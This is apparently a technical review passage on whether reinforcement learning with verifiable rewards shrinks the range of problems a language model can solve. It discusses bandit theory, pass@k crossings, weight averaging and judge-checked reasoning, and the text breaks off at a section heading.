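In reinforcement learning, the model trains on its own answers, so a loss of variety must have a different explanation. Dang and colleagues analyze a bandit, a standard toy problem in which a learner repeatedly chooses among options and receives a reward. Several good options give a reward of 1, and one bad option gives 0. Each option i has a score z_i, and the learner chooses it with probability p_i proportional to exp(z_i).

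Under REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning algorithm, the learner draws an option, receives a reward r and changes every score:

z_i ← z_i + η · r · (d_i − p_i)

Here, d_i is 1 for the option drawn and 0 for the others, and η is the step size. Suppose η = 0.2 and two good options, A and B, each have a probability of 0.5, while the bad option's probability is already negligible. If the learner draws A, A's score rises by 0.1 and B's falls by 0.1, so A's probability becomes 0.55 and the next draw is more likely to be A again. Both options have a reward of 1, so the reward does nothing to restore the even split.

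While the bad option still has some probability, the more likely of two good options also gains more on average, because the average change in a good option's score is η · p_i · p_bad.

The theorem covers REINFORCE and a simplified GRPO, both without a KL penalty. If the step size is small enough, the probability of choosing the bad option falls towards zero and, with probability 1, the learner ends up choosing a single good option almost every time.

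The published proof has a gap for REINFORCE. It shows that the expected odds in favor of the leading option rise, but the argument requires the expected odds against it to fall. In the example, once A's probability is 0.55, the next update raises both the odds for A and the odds against A by about 2% on average. REINFORCE may therefore switch from one leading option to another instead of settling permanently on one.

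The argument is stronger for GRPO. It changes the scores only when a group contains both right and wrong answers, and correct answers that are already more likely then gain more on average. In *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026) simulated GRPO without a KL penalty on a small set of outputs, three of them correct. Even when the correct outputs started with equal probabilities, training concentrated on an arbitrary one of them.

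With a KL penalty towards the initial policy, the good options instead keep their initial proportions if REINFORCE converges. In the formula for the RLHF optimum π\*, the starting probabilities of options with the same reward r are multiplied by the same factor, exp(r/β), so their ratio stays the same. For example, if good options A and B start at 0.30 and 0.10 and β is 0.1, they end at about 0.75 and 0.25.

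The penalty thus preserves the initial balance among good options but cannot improve it. *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (Gai, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) identifies a bias even in this case, because each correct answer gains probability in proportion to its starting probability. In the example, A gains 45 percentage points and B gains 15, although the ratio of their probabilities stays at three to one.

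### How far the bandit carries over

In the bandit, losing variety does no harm, because a learner that always picks the same good option has θ = 1 and perfect pass@k. A drop in pass@k on test problems requires weights shared across problems, which the bandit leaves out. Training may strengthen a method that works on the training problems and so make the model use it on other problems where it fails. Dang and colleagues take their theorems as a reason to start reinforcement learning from a varied model, but the theorems do not prove that this spillover happens.

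The assumption of equal rewards also matters. If the options are solution methods, some will succeed more often than others. Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, prove that when the reward gap is large enough relative to β, even the KL-penalized optimum puts nearly all probability on the best method. Suppose that before training a model uses two methods equally often, and that one succeeds 90% of the time and the other 70%. If β is 0.05 and training can change only how often the model uses each method, the better method has a probability of 98% at the optimum.

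That last condition is a strong one. If training could also weed out the failed attempts within each method, the same objective would give the better method only 56%. Real training probably does some of both. Huang and colleagues also saw accuracy drop suddenly late in runs with GRPO and a KL penalty. They call this collapse, and it is a more drastic failure than losing pass@k while pass@1 improves.

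The convergence result for the KL penalty assumes that the learner eventually tries every option. Gai and colleagues point out that a correct answer can only earn a reward if the model samples it. An answer with a probability of 0.001 appears in only 1.6% of groups of 16 rollouts. A rare correct method may therefore never benefit from training, even though the KL penalty would in theory preserve its share.

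### Averaging early and late weights

Since early checkpoints had better pass@k and late ones better pass@1, Dang and colleagues combined them. They adapted WiSE-FT, a method that Wortsman and colleagues had proposed in 2022 to make fine-tuned models more robust on unfamiliar data. It sets every weight of a new model to

w = δ · w_early + (1 − δ) · w_late

The original method used the pretrained weights as w_early. For the school mathematics runs, Dang and colleagues instead used the checkpoint after one epoch and usually set δ to 0.5. The result is a single model that needs no more compute to run than either checkpoint.

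With a suitable δ, the averaged model had a higher pass@1 than the last checkpoint and a higher pass@k than the early one. Averaging reduced both the mean error and its variance across problems. On MATH-500, the averaged Gemma model also did 5–7% better than the last checkpoint when a reward model or a majority vote, rather than an oracle, chose among the samples. GRPO reached higher accuracy with less data when it started from the averaged model than when it started from the early or the late checkpoint.

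The researchers give no theory of why averaging weights should preserve both strengths, and most of their tests use models with at most 2 billion parameters. But similar methods have worked elsewhere. Zhou and Li took a model trained on Countdown, late in reinforcement learning, and blended the weights of nine later layers with those from an early checkpoint. With 64 samples on each of 100 problems, the share of valid solutions that the model found rose from 0.111 to 0.152. Pass@1 went from 0.278 to 0.305, which could be chance, so variety increased without a clear loss of accuracy.

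*Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) describes a similar method, which restores selected layers of a post-trained model. On jokes, poems and stories, it raised diversity by 42.5% on average and lowered judged quality by 2.1%. It also improved pass@k for k from 1 to 64 on GSM8K problems that the post-trained model got wrong when it always chose the most likely token. This selection favors any altered version of the model, so the result is weaker evidence than a gain on the full test set would be.

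### Why a higher temperature is not a substitute

When Dang and colleagues raised the sampling temperature for Gemma's last checkpoint to 1.5, the two peaks in the histogram flattened and the variance fell, but the mean error, the other term in the bound, rose. A higher temperature gives more probability to alternative methods, but also to wrong numbers and faulty steps. At the temperatures they tried, up to 1.6, no ordinary Gemma checkpoint reached the pass@k of the final averaged model. Min-p sampling, which excludes tokens that are very unlikely compared with the most likely one, did not remove the tradeoff.

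Zhou and Li's model showed the same trade-off on a small scale. Raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1.0 increased the share of solutions found from 0.111 to 0.127 but reduced pass@1 from 0.278 to 0.264. The increase in solutions found was less than half the gain from blending layers.

Ordinary sampling also wastes attempts by repeating answers. To estimate this waste, Dang and colleagues calculated the success rate if the k attempts were instead the model's k most probable *different* final answers. For the last Qwen checkpoint, the chance of including the correct answer would rise from 0.547 to 0.730 with two attempts, and from 0.737 to 0.878 with eight. This is more a benchmark than a usable method, because finding the most probable answers itself takes many samples. But it suggests that on many problems where the model's most probable answer is wrong, the correct one is among the next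 few most probable.

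## Reinforcement learning against the base model at hundreds of attempts

While Dang and colleagues compared checkpoints of the same model, Yue and colleagues compared models from before and after RLVR, giving each up to 1,024 attempts per problem. In most of their comparisons, the tuned model did better with one attempt, but the starting model solved more problems with many attempts. They conclude that RLVR makes a model find solutions more reliably without giving it new ones, but the pass@k curves alone are not enough to support that conclusion.

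### Models, benchmarks and sampling settings

For the main comparisons in mathematics and code, Yue and colleagues used tuned models that other groups had released. They trained their own models to compare algorithms.

| Task | Starting models | Source of the tuned models | Algorithms | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Llama 3.1 8B; Qwen2.5 7B, 14B and 32B; Qwen2.5-Math-7B (all base models) | SimpleRL-Zoo, Oat-Zero, DAPO | GRPO and variants | GSM8K, MATH500, Minerva, Olympiad, AIME24, AMC23 |
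| Code | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M; DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Code-R1, DeepCoder | GRPO | LiveCodeBench, HumanEval+, MBPP+ |
| Images | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Own training with EasyR1 | GRPO | MathVista, MathVision |
| Comparison of algorithms | Qwen2.5-7B (base model) | Own training with VeRL | PPO, GRPO, Reinforce++, RLOO, ReMax, DAPO | Omni-MATH, MATH500 |

For code and images, Yue and colleagues followed common practice and started from models that had already gone through some post-training. Reinforcement learning directly from a base model tends to be unstable and less effective on these tasks.

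Both models in each pair answered at a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95, usually with a limit of 16,384 tokens. A top-p of 0.95 limits sampling to the smallest set of most likely next tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 95%. The prompts contained no worked examples (few-shot examples), which researchers often give base models to show them the expected format. Without them, the base models often produced badly formatted or nonsensical answers. These answers lower the base models' scores, so they may exaggerate the tuned models' lead on a single attempt, but they cannot explain why the base models win at large k.

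Sampling settings can make a tuned model look narrower than it is. Suppose the base model gives one token a probability of 0.8 and an alternative 0.2. A temperature of 0.6 changes these to 0.91 and 0.09, and with a top-p of 0.95 both tokens can still be sampled. If tuning moves the original split to 0.9 and 0.1, the same temperature changes it to 0.975 and 0.025. The first token now exceeds the 0.95 threshold by itself, so top-p removes the alternative (assuming the software applies temperature first, as it usually does). A solution that depends on the alternative will then never appear, however many samples are drawn, even though the model still gives it some probability.

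Yue and colleagues drew 128 samples per problem on GSM8K, MATH500 and Minerva, and 1,024 on AIME24 and AMC23. Their argument depends most on the pass@k estimates at the largest k, which are also the noisiest because the curves extend to k = n, the number of samples drawn.

### Where the curves cross

On Minerva, a set of quantitative science problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led the tuned model by about nine points at k = 128. On AIME24, the Oat-Zero and DAPO models started almost 30 points ahead of their base models, but the base models still overtook them as k increased. Results on code were similar. On LiveCodeBench, Code-R1 raised pass@1 from 23.8% to 28.1%, but at k = 128 it solved 42.8% of the problems, while its starting model solved about 50%. The paper gives the size of this benchmark as 279 problems in one passage and 880 in another, but its overlap analysis uses problem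 numbers above 400, which fits only the larger figure. With 880 problems, the standard error of the gap at k = 128 is at most about 2.4 points, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

Yue and colleagues also tested problems with images, after using reinforcement learning to train the starting model on geometry questions. They removed the multiple-choice questions from the two benchmarks because a model sampled repeatedly would soon guess the answers. This left 460 problems in MathVista and 114 in MathVision. The starting model again had higher coverage than the trained model.

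Yue and colleagues report that the crossings occur at k in "the tens or hundreds". They show individual crossings only in plots, but their printed scores give limits for some of them. Yang measured other crossings more precisely, using the same temperature and top-p. The first four rows of the table come from Yue and colleagues, and the last four come from Yang.

| Starting model | Tuned model | Problems | Where the starting model takes the lead |
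|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | SimpleRL-Zoo | Minerva | before k = 128 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M | Code-R1 | LiveCodeBench | before k = 128 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | GRPO, 150 steps | Omni-MATH, test part | before k = 256 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | GRPO, 150 steps | MATH500 | still behind at k = 256 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | DeepScaleR-1.5B | 1,060 competition problems | between k = 11 and k = 61 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | ProRL-1.5B | the same 1,060 | between k = 12 and k = 63 |
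| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | AceReason-Nemotron-7B, Skywork-OR1-7B | the same 1,060 | no supported lead up to k = 128 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | four GRPO runs | 3,000 new problems | near k = 200 |

Someone who plans only a handful of retries is better off with the tuned model in all of these cases.

Yang also re-tested nine released models, including the four SimpleRL-Zoo models that Yue and colleagues used, on a common set of 1,000 problems with limits of 3,000 to 16,000 tokens. Only one model showed a statistically supported crossing, and only narrowly. None did after a correction for testing several models. Crossings may still exist, since a real loss of a few points is hard to detect with 1,000 problems. A single plotted crossing is weak evidence, but the agreement among Yue's many comparisons adds some support. That support is limited because the comparisons share benchmarks and most of the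 starting models are from the Qwen family.

The token limit can also determine whether a crossing appears. On the same 1,000 problems, Yang found no crossing for DeepScaleR at 8,000 tokens, an unsupported one at 16,000 and a supported one at 32,000. When the starting model reasons at length, a limit near 16,000 tokens may therefore hide some of the tuned model's loss of coverage.

### Coverage falls as training continues

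The clearest numbers come from Yue and colleagues, who used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 competition problems from Omni-MATH. They tested it on those problems, on another 821 from the same source, and on MATH500. Each cell gives pass@1, then pass@256, in percent.

| Checkpoint | Omni-MATH, training part | Omni-MATH, test part | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 9.9 / 67.2 | 10.2 / 69.1 | 34.5 / 96.2 |
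| 150 steps | 26.1 / 66.3 | 25.1 / 68.3 | 74.4 / 97.2 |
| 300 steps | 33.6 / 65.3 | 27.1 / 66.6 | 75.4 / 96.0 |
| 450 steps | 42.5 / 64.3 | 28.3 / 63.9 | 76.3 / 95.4 |

In this run, most of the improvement on the test problems came in the first 150 steps, before most of the narrowing. Over those steps, test pass@1 rose 14.9 points and pass@256 fell 0.8. Between steps 150 and 450, test pass@1 rose only 3.2 points and pass@256 fell 4.4. On the training problems, pass@1 rose from 26.1% to 42.5% over the same later steps, while pass@256 fell two points.

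The final checkpoint solved a net 58 fewer of the 2,000 training problems than the base model, and about 43 fewer of the 821 test problems. As a share, the loss was nearly twice as large on the new problems. On MATH500, the final checkpoint solved only four fewer problems out of 500 than the base model, and after 150 steps the tuned model had solved five more. The paper's summary therefore overstates its results when it says that base models overtake tuned models on every benchmark.

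### Success rates and solved problems

Yue and colleagues plotted histograms of the share of correct samples per problem, or success rate, to see how the average had changed. After RLVR, more problems had a success rate near 1 and fewer had a low but positive one, so the tuned model had become reliable on many problems that the base model solved only occasionally. The number of problems with no correct sample also rose. Dang and colleagues saw a similar shift toward both extremes during supervised fine-tuning as well.

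The model may still be able to solve some of these problems, but less often, since a problem with θ = 0.005 yields no correct answer in 128 samples about 53% of the time. This lower success rate also reduces coverage within the budget.

A histogram also doesn't show which problems moved where. In an example from Yang, the starting model solved each of two AIME24 problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After ProRL training, the model solved one of them in 105 attempts and the other in none. The base model's success rate alone is therefore not enough to predict whether a problem will end up at the top or the bottom of the range.

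The overlap analysis compares the models problem by problem. On AIME24, the Qwen2.5-7B base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and the SimpleRL-Zoo model solved 19, all of which the base model also solved. For LiveCodeBench, Yue and colleagues list the solved problems only for those numbered 400 to 450. The starting model solved 23 of these and Code-R1 solved 20, all of which the starting model also solved except problem 430.

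These lists show that the tuned model solved hardly any problems that the base model did not, but the lists are short. Four AIME24 problems were solved by only one of the two models, and chance alone would give all four to the same model one time in eight. The larger gap on the whole of LiveCodeBench is better evidence that tuning reduced the range of problems the model can solve.

On MATH500, the tuned model solved about five problems that the base model initially missed. When Yue and colleagues drew 1,024 samples from the base model on each of these, it solved them all. This fairly tests whether the base model could solve those problems, but a fair comparison of coverage would also need 1,024 samples from the tuned model on each problem that only the base model had solved.

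### Perplexity of the tuned model's answers

Solving the same problems does not require the same reasoning. To compare the reasoning itself, Yue and colleagues measured the *perplexity* of the tuned model's answers under the base model. For an answer with T tokens it is

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) · sum of log P(token))

where P(token) is the probability that the base model gives each token after the problem and all earlier tokens. A perplexity of 1 would mean that the base model was certain of every token, and higher values mean that the text is less typical of it.

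They took two AIME24 problems and drew 16 answers to each from the base model and from its SimpleRL-Zoo version. Measured under the base model, the tuned model's answers had perplexities in the lower part of the range for the base model's answers. In a separate check on ten problems, with 32 answers to each, this perplexity fell further as RLVR continued. Training was evidently moving the model towards text to which the base model already gave high probability.

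Yue and colleagues infer from this that the tuned model's reasoning paths all exist in the base model's distribution. Perplexity is too coarse to show that, because it averages over tokens and a solution may depend on a single one. In an answer of 1,000 tokens, a token with a probability of one in a million under the base model raises the perplexity by only about 1.4% compared with a token that had a probability of one. An answer could therefore have a typical perplexity and still contain a step that the base model would almost never take.

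Low perplexity also does not make an answer likely to appear. With a perplexity of 1.2, a particular 1,000-token answer has a probability of about 10^−79. Pass@k depends on the total probability of all correct answers, which perplexity does not measure.

Looking for the tuned model's steps in actual samples from the starting model is more informative. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) does this for physics problems, as part of comparing 20 released models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters with the reasoning models they started from. It checks 144 problems that only the tuned model had solved. In a random sample, a human confirmed ten new steps in the tuned models' solutions, nine of which also occurred in the starting models' samples. This agrees with Yue's interpretation, although ten steps are few and the study counts a problem as unsolved after only eight failed attempts.

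### Hand-checked reasoning

To check for lucky guesses, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems each model had solved, those with a success rate below 5%. On GSM8K, each model had 25 such problems. The base model had at least one correct derivation for 24 of them and the tuned model for 23.

For AIME24, they first removed problems that looked easy to guess. They had Qwen2.5-7B answer without any reasoning and discarded every problem it got right at least once but in less than 5% of attempts. Eighteen of the 30 problems remained, and the curves on these followed the same pattern as before. Among the hardest solved problems, the base model had a correct derivation for five out of six, with a seventh too ambiguous to judge, and the tuned model had one for four out of six. For the image questions, both models had a correct derivation for seven of the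 eight problems checked.

The base model's rare successes are thus mostly real. The checks are weaker evidence for its *lead*, because the counts for the two models are nearly equal. They are also harder to carry out than they sound. One of the two AIME24 answers that the paper prints as correct base-model reasoning contains two errors. The task is to count the residents of a town who own all four of certain items. The model adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 to get 1,924 instead of 2,024, and later uses 805 where it should have 905. The errors cancel, so it still gets the right answer, 73. Code avoids most of this difficulty because a program rarely passes a full set of unit tests by accident, so the LiveCodeBench result is stronger evidence than a result from a small mathematics benchmark.

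### Changing the algorithm

Another algorithm might avoid the narrowing if it is specific to GRPO. Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with six algorithms in the same software. They compare the algorithms by the *sampling efficiency gap*, which is the base model's pass@256 minus the tuned model's pass@1. A gap of zero would mean that the tuned model succeeds in one attempt as often as the base model does within 256. The values below are for the 821 Omni-MATH test problems, with the gap calculated from the printed scores.

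| Model | Pass@1 | Pass@256 | Sampling efficiency gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.2 | 69.1 | 58.9 |
| GRPO | 25.1 | 68.3 | 44.0 |
| PPO | 26.8 | 69.2 | 42.3 |
| ReMax | 23.8 | 67.5 | 45.3 |
| RLOO | 28.1 | 69.2 | 41.0 |
| Reinforce++ | 28.0 | 69.7 | 41.1 |
| DAPO | 26.5 | 67.0 | 42.6 |

(The paper's text gives RLOO a gap of 42.6 and GRPO one of 43.9, which doesn't quite match these scores.)

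The six algorithms each closed 23% to 30% of the original gap, so the choice among them made little difference to how often a single attempt succeeded. DAPO had the best accuracy on the training problems but needed three to six times as many samples per batch.

The pass@256 results are less favorable to the paper's thesis. PPO, RLOO and Reinforce++ equaled or slightly exceeded the base model, and on MATH500 all six algorithms exceeded it. The GRPO scores are identical to those of the 150-step checkpoint, before most of the narrowing had occurred. The comparison shows that the six algorithms behave alike early in training, but not that they would all lose coverage later or lose the same amount.

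The sampling efficiency gap also depends on the arbitrary choice of 256 samples for the base model. With 1,024, the base model's score could only rise, and every tuned model would appear less efficient without having changed.

### More rollouts, a KL penalty and a higher temperature

Raising the number of rollouts from eight to 32 makes rare correct answers more likely to be sampled and rewarded. For a problem with θ = 0.01, the chance that at least one rollout is correct rises from 8% to 28%. Yue and colleagues got a higher pass@128 with this change, though the base model still overtook the tuned one. They had the resources for only 220 training steps with 32 rollouts, and pass@1 was lower because the model had not converged. Since pass@256 falls as training continues, some of the gain in pass@128 may have come from stopping early.

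They also tried a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.001. Pass@1 was about the same as without the penalty, but pass@128 was much lower. Kirk and colleagues found something similar in preference tuning, where larger penalties gave less varied summaries. A coefficient this small constrains the model only weakly, and one run is limited evidence, but the experiment does not support the idea that a standard KL penalty protects coverage.

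Another possibility is that RLVR has much the same effect as a lower sampling temperature, which a user could reverse. Yue and colleagues tested this by raising the tuned model's temperature until its output entropy matched the base model's at 0.6. On AMC23, for example, the tuned model's entropy rose from 0.22 at a temperature of 0.6 to 0.47 at 0.9, where it matched the base model's. The higher temperature improved the tuned model's coverage slightly, but the base model still did better at large k.

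Lower entropy therefore accounts for only part of the loss. Models with equal entropy can still differ in how varied their solutions are, because entropy is averaged over tokens and a model can vary its phrasing while choosing the same method every time. The control rules out the simplest explanation, that the tuned model is the base model sampled at a lower temperature, but does not explain why particular solutions disappear.

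All of these models have at most 32 billion parameters. In a preliminary test at larger scale, Yue and colleagues sampled Magistral Medium, which Mistral trained purely with RLVR and which performed close to the best reasoning models of mid-2025. It did much better than its starting model on one attempt, but the gap shrank as k grew. A shrinking gap is weaker evidence than curves that cross, because two models that solve nearly every problem must have similar scores.

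### Distillation raises the whole curve

Distillation trains a model to reproduce answers written by a stronger one. Yue and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with three models trained from it: an instruction-tuned version, the RLVR version from Oat-Zero, and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which was trained on long solutions by DeepSeek-R1. The distilled model's pass@k was well above the base model's at every k they measured, so it was more accurate on one attempt and also solved more problems in total.

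The contrast between RLVR and distillation makes sense because RLVR trains a model on its own samples, with a single bit of feedback on each, while distillation trains it on complete solutions to problems that it might never have solved alone. The contrast also shows that accuracy can rise without reducing coverage. But the two methods don't use the same information, since the distilled model had a much stronger teacher.

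Yue and colleagues conclude that distillation adds new reasoning patterns. The pass@k curve alone does not prove this, for the same reason that a lower curve does not prove that RLVR adds none. The base model might already use a correct method once in 100,000 attempts, too rarely to show up in its samples, and distillation could have made that method common.

### From lower coverage to a limit on ability

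In the paper's tests, many RLVR models solved fewer problems than their starting models within 128 to 1,024 samples, at one set of sampling settings. The paper's interpretation is that a tuned model's reasoning abilities "originate from and are bounded by the base model". The test result could be true even if this interpretation is wrong, because a tuned model can solve fewer problems overall and still solve a few that no realistic number of base-model samples would have solved.

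Yue and colleagues state their conclusion more strongly in some places than in others. On their project page, they describe the results as proof that RLVR improves sampling efficiency but not reasoning capacity. In the Q&A on the same page, they deny claiming that reinforcement learning cannot go beyond the base model, and they do not rule out that larger models and more data would change the outcome. In their NeurIPS talk, they say that current open-source RLVR "may not yet" have produced new strategies like those the Go program AlphaGo found.

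The reply about random guessing on their page gives a more useful form of the argument. A language model assigns some probability to any text, so what matters is how large that probability is. If a correct answer has a probability of 1 in 10,000 or 100,000, training with millions of samples may find it and make it common, but at 1 in 10 billion, training will almost certainly never see it. On this view, the base model limits what RLVR can find at the start. The limit is less clear later, because each update changes the model that produces the next rollouts, and an answer that was too unlikely to be sampled at first may become likely enough after several hundred steps.

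Whether such a change counts as a new ability depends on how many attempts are allowed. AceReason-Nemotron, a tuned version of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, solved four AIME24 problems on which the starting model had failed in 64 samples, according to its developers. When Yue and colleagues sampled the starting model further, it solved three of the four within 1,024 samples and the last after 5,120. This is evidence of the starting model's potential, as they argue. But if θ on the last problem is about 1 in 5,120, a user with 64 attempts has roughly a 1.2% chance of solving it with the starting model, so for that user the tuned model has what is in practice a new ability.

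Other training runs have also had different outcomes. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) found that reinforcement learning lowered pass@32 when it followed supervised fine-tuning but raised it when applied directly to a pretraining checkpoint. The increase does not necessarily contradict the results above, since several of those crossings occur beyond k = 32. Two other 2026 papers are harder to reconcile with a general limit. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, a tool-using model's lead on one group of tasks grew with k up to 64. In *AuXSpec*, a 27-billion-parameter model that writes program specifications stayed ahead of its starting model at every k up to 256. It solved 33 problems that the starting model did not, and missed one that the starting model solved.

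## Whether the base model really solves more problems

Yue and colleagues plotted their crossing pass@k curves by counting a problem as solved if at least one of a model's hundreds of samples ended in the right answer. Critics object that many of these right answers are guesses, and that the tuned models had too little training, or the wrong kind, to learn anything new. Researchers who tracked individual problems found that RLVR adds some problems to the set a model can solve but usually removes more.

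### Right answers from wrong reasoning

AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Someone guessing at random 1,024 times would have a 64% chance of hitting the right one, so with enough samples a model can appear to solve a problem when it has only guessed the answer.

In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) therefore count a sample as a success only if both its answer and its reasoning are correct. They call this measure CoT-Pass@K, after "chain of thought", the reasoning a model writes before its answer, and estimate it with the usual pass@k formula.

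One study compared Qwen2.5-32B, a base model, with DAPO-Qwen-32B, which was trained from it with RLVR on 17,000 math problems. When only the final answer counted, the base model caught up with the tuned model and overtook it, as Yue and colleagues had found. With CoT-Pass@K, which also requires the reasoning to be correct, the tuned model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every k up to 1,024. The gap was larger on AIME 2025, which was held after the base model's training cutoff, so the base model could not have memorized the solutions.

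The other benchmarks gave weaker evidence. On MATH-500 and AMC23, the base model could solve the problems correctly given enough attempts. On Minerva, the tuned model showed no improvement. Wen and colleagues suggest that Minerva's physics problems and free-form answers were too different from the training data, which had only whole-number answers.

Checking this many derivations by hand was impractical, so the researchers used another language model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, as a judge. It checked each derivation three times, and they plotted the results for accepting a derivation when any, most or all of the checks passed. They also read some of the cases in which the base model had occasionally found the right answer but never with reasoning that the judge accepted. One such problem involves rhombi whose corners lie on a hyperbola and whose diagonals cross at the origin. The base model's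 solution assumes that the rhombus is a square and places the crossing point away from the origin, yet it reaches the correct answer, 480.

### How far to trust the judge

Three checks may protect less than they seem to. Suppose the judge accepts a flawed derivation 20% of the time. If its errors are independent, the derivation will pass all three checks only 0.8% of the time. Wen and colleagues justify the strictest rule with this kind of calculation. But the same model judges the same text each time, so an error it cannot detect will pass all three checks, and in the worst case the rate stays at 20%.

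When a judge wrongly rejects sound derivations, a model with few of them is more likely to lose credit for a problem it solved. If the judge rejects a third of sound derivations at random, a tuned model with 400 for a problem will almost certainly still get credit, but a base model with only two has a one in nine chance of losing both and getting no credit.

The judge may also favor the tuned model's style. Its instructions list missing steps and incomplete justification as errors, so a short derivation can be sound and still fail because it skips steps. In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) found that answers on AIME 2024 averaged 1,247 tokens for the base model Qwen2.5-32B and 6,908 for the tuned DAPO-Qwen-32B. Wen and colleagues call using a model as the judge a key limitation, and mention that the tuned model may have learned to write more reasoning in which this particular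 judge finds no error.

How strictly to grade a derivation is partly a matter of choice. Yue and colleagues accepted a base-model derivation in which two arithmetic errors cancel out, while a judge told to look for calculation errors should reject it. Checking by hand, they found a correct derivation for most of the hardest problems the base model had solved, but they checked very few problems.

Another experiment by Wen and colleagues depends less on the judge. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on the DAPO model's answers to its training questions, and the fine-tuned model nearly matched the DAPO model's pass@1 on AIME. Answers from later in RLVR training were generally better to train on than earlier ones, even among answers in which the judge had found errors. RLVR evidently improved the reasoning in a way another model could learn from. The experiment doesn't show whether the base model could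 have produced the same reasoning in a thousand attempts.

### Why rewarding answers can improve reasoning

RLVR rewards only the final answer, but Wen and colleagues prove that this can still favor sound reasoning. Let a be the probability that sound reasoning leads to the right answer, and b the probability that flawed reasoning does. If a is larger than b, sound reasoning earns an above-average reward, and GRPO makes it more likely. For example, suppose 20% of rollouts use sound reasoning, a is 0.9 and b is 0.1. Those rollouts earn an average reward of 0.9, compared with 0.26 across all rollouts.

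The theorem assumes a large group of rollouts and a model that already produces some sound reasoning, and it does not cover new problems. It explains how training can replace lucky guesses with derivations, but it is equally compatible with the view that RLVR amplifies reasoning the base model already produces.

The improvement can also stop early, because under GRPO the model learns nothing more from a question once every rollout reaches the right answer. When Wen and colleagues repeated the DAPO training, most training questions were close to this point after 400 steps. On the median such question, the judge still rejected the reasoning behind about 30% of the right answers.

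### Programs are harder to guess

Wen and colleagues used ordinary pass@k for code because a program that passes a full set of tests is rarely a lucky guess. AceReason-Nemotron-7B did better than its starting model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, on most of six versions of LiveCodeBench, with k up to 1,024. Skywork-OR1-7B, which has the same starting model, also kept a lead on the newest version, and that lead came entirely from the medium and hard problems.

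These results show that the starting model doesn't always solve more problems at large k. They are consistent with Yue and colleagues' finding that Code-R1 fell behind on LiveCodeBench, because Code-R1 had a different starting model and different training.

In mathematics, by contrast, Skywork-OR1-Math-7B had no clear lead over the distilled model at large k, even when the judge checked the reasoning. Wen and colleagues suspect that the distilled model had already learned most of what it could learn from RLVR. Guessing could plausibly explain the base model's lead on AIME, where answers are short and the problems are hard, but it cannot explain the losses on code that Yue and colleagues found.

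### Problems gained and problems lost

Wu and colleagues counted the problems that a model began to solve after RLVR and those it stopped solving. They define a model's *empirical support* as the set of correct answers it gives with a probability above a small threshold, ε. In practice, they count a correct answer as part of the support if it appears among the samples they draw. If none of 8,192 samples is correct, we can be 95% confident that the probability of a correct answer in a single sample is below about 0.0004.

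Different derivations of the same answer count as one, so for a problem with a single right answer, the support shows only whether the model can solve it. The number of samples went up to 8,192 for mathematics, 16,384 for Reasoning Gym (a collection of puzzles) and 2,048 for other tasks, including factual questions, science and coding. In the table, "gained" means that only the tuned model solved the problem, and "lost" means that only the starting model did.

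| Tuned model | Mathematics: gained | Mathematics: lost | Other tasks: gained | Other tasks: lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B, version 1 | 5 | 56 | 31 | 107 |
| ProRL-1.5B, version 2 | 9 | 62 | 39 | 113 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-7B | 5 | 9 | 23 | 47 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2 | 34 | 24 | 52 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-14B | 5 | 15 | 3 | 8 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, 14B | 8 | 12 | 8 | 11 |
| OLMo-2 1B | 83 | 104 | – | – |
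| Kangheng-OVR-7B (images) | 3 | 4 | – | – |

Most problems had the same outcome before and after post-training. The second version of ProRL, for example, solved 2,388 problems that its starting model also solved. But every post-trained model newly failed more problems than it newly solved.

Some of these changes are due to chance, because a problem with θ near the threshold may yield a correct answer in one set of samples and none in the next. But if training had changed nothing, gains and losses would be about equal. The imbalance is far too large to be chance for both ProRL versions and Skywork, and it is probably real for the two AceReason models. Chance could explain it for the last three models in the table.

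For every non-mathematical problem that Skywork-OR1-7B newly solved here, it lost about two that its starting model could solve, although it beat that model at every sampling budget on LiveCodeBench. The same training can therefore help a model solve more problems of one kind but fewer of others.

OLMo-2 also differs from the other models because about a tenth of the mathematics problems it solved after training were ones it had not solved before. Wu and colleagues conclude that RLVR rarely adds solutions. That conclusion fits their models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters better than it fits OLMo-2, which is smaller.

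The losses are mostly on problems that the base model rarely solved. Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, found this pattern in three ordinary GRPO training runs with different random seeds, so it is unlikely to be an accident of one run.

When a tuned model newly solves a problem on its first attempt, the base model could often already solve it with repeated sampling. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, always choosing the most likely token, got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. The base model solved all 29 when given 64 random samples per problem. Its average success rate on them was 23.5%, so these were fairly easy problems, and harder ones might give a different result. In the same study, most of the benefit of short training came from better formatting, while longer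 training also improved reasoning modestly.

### Is the training objective responsible?

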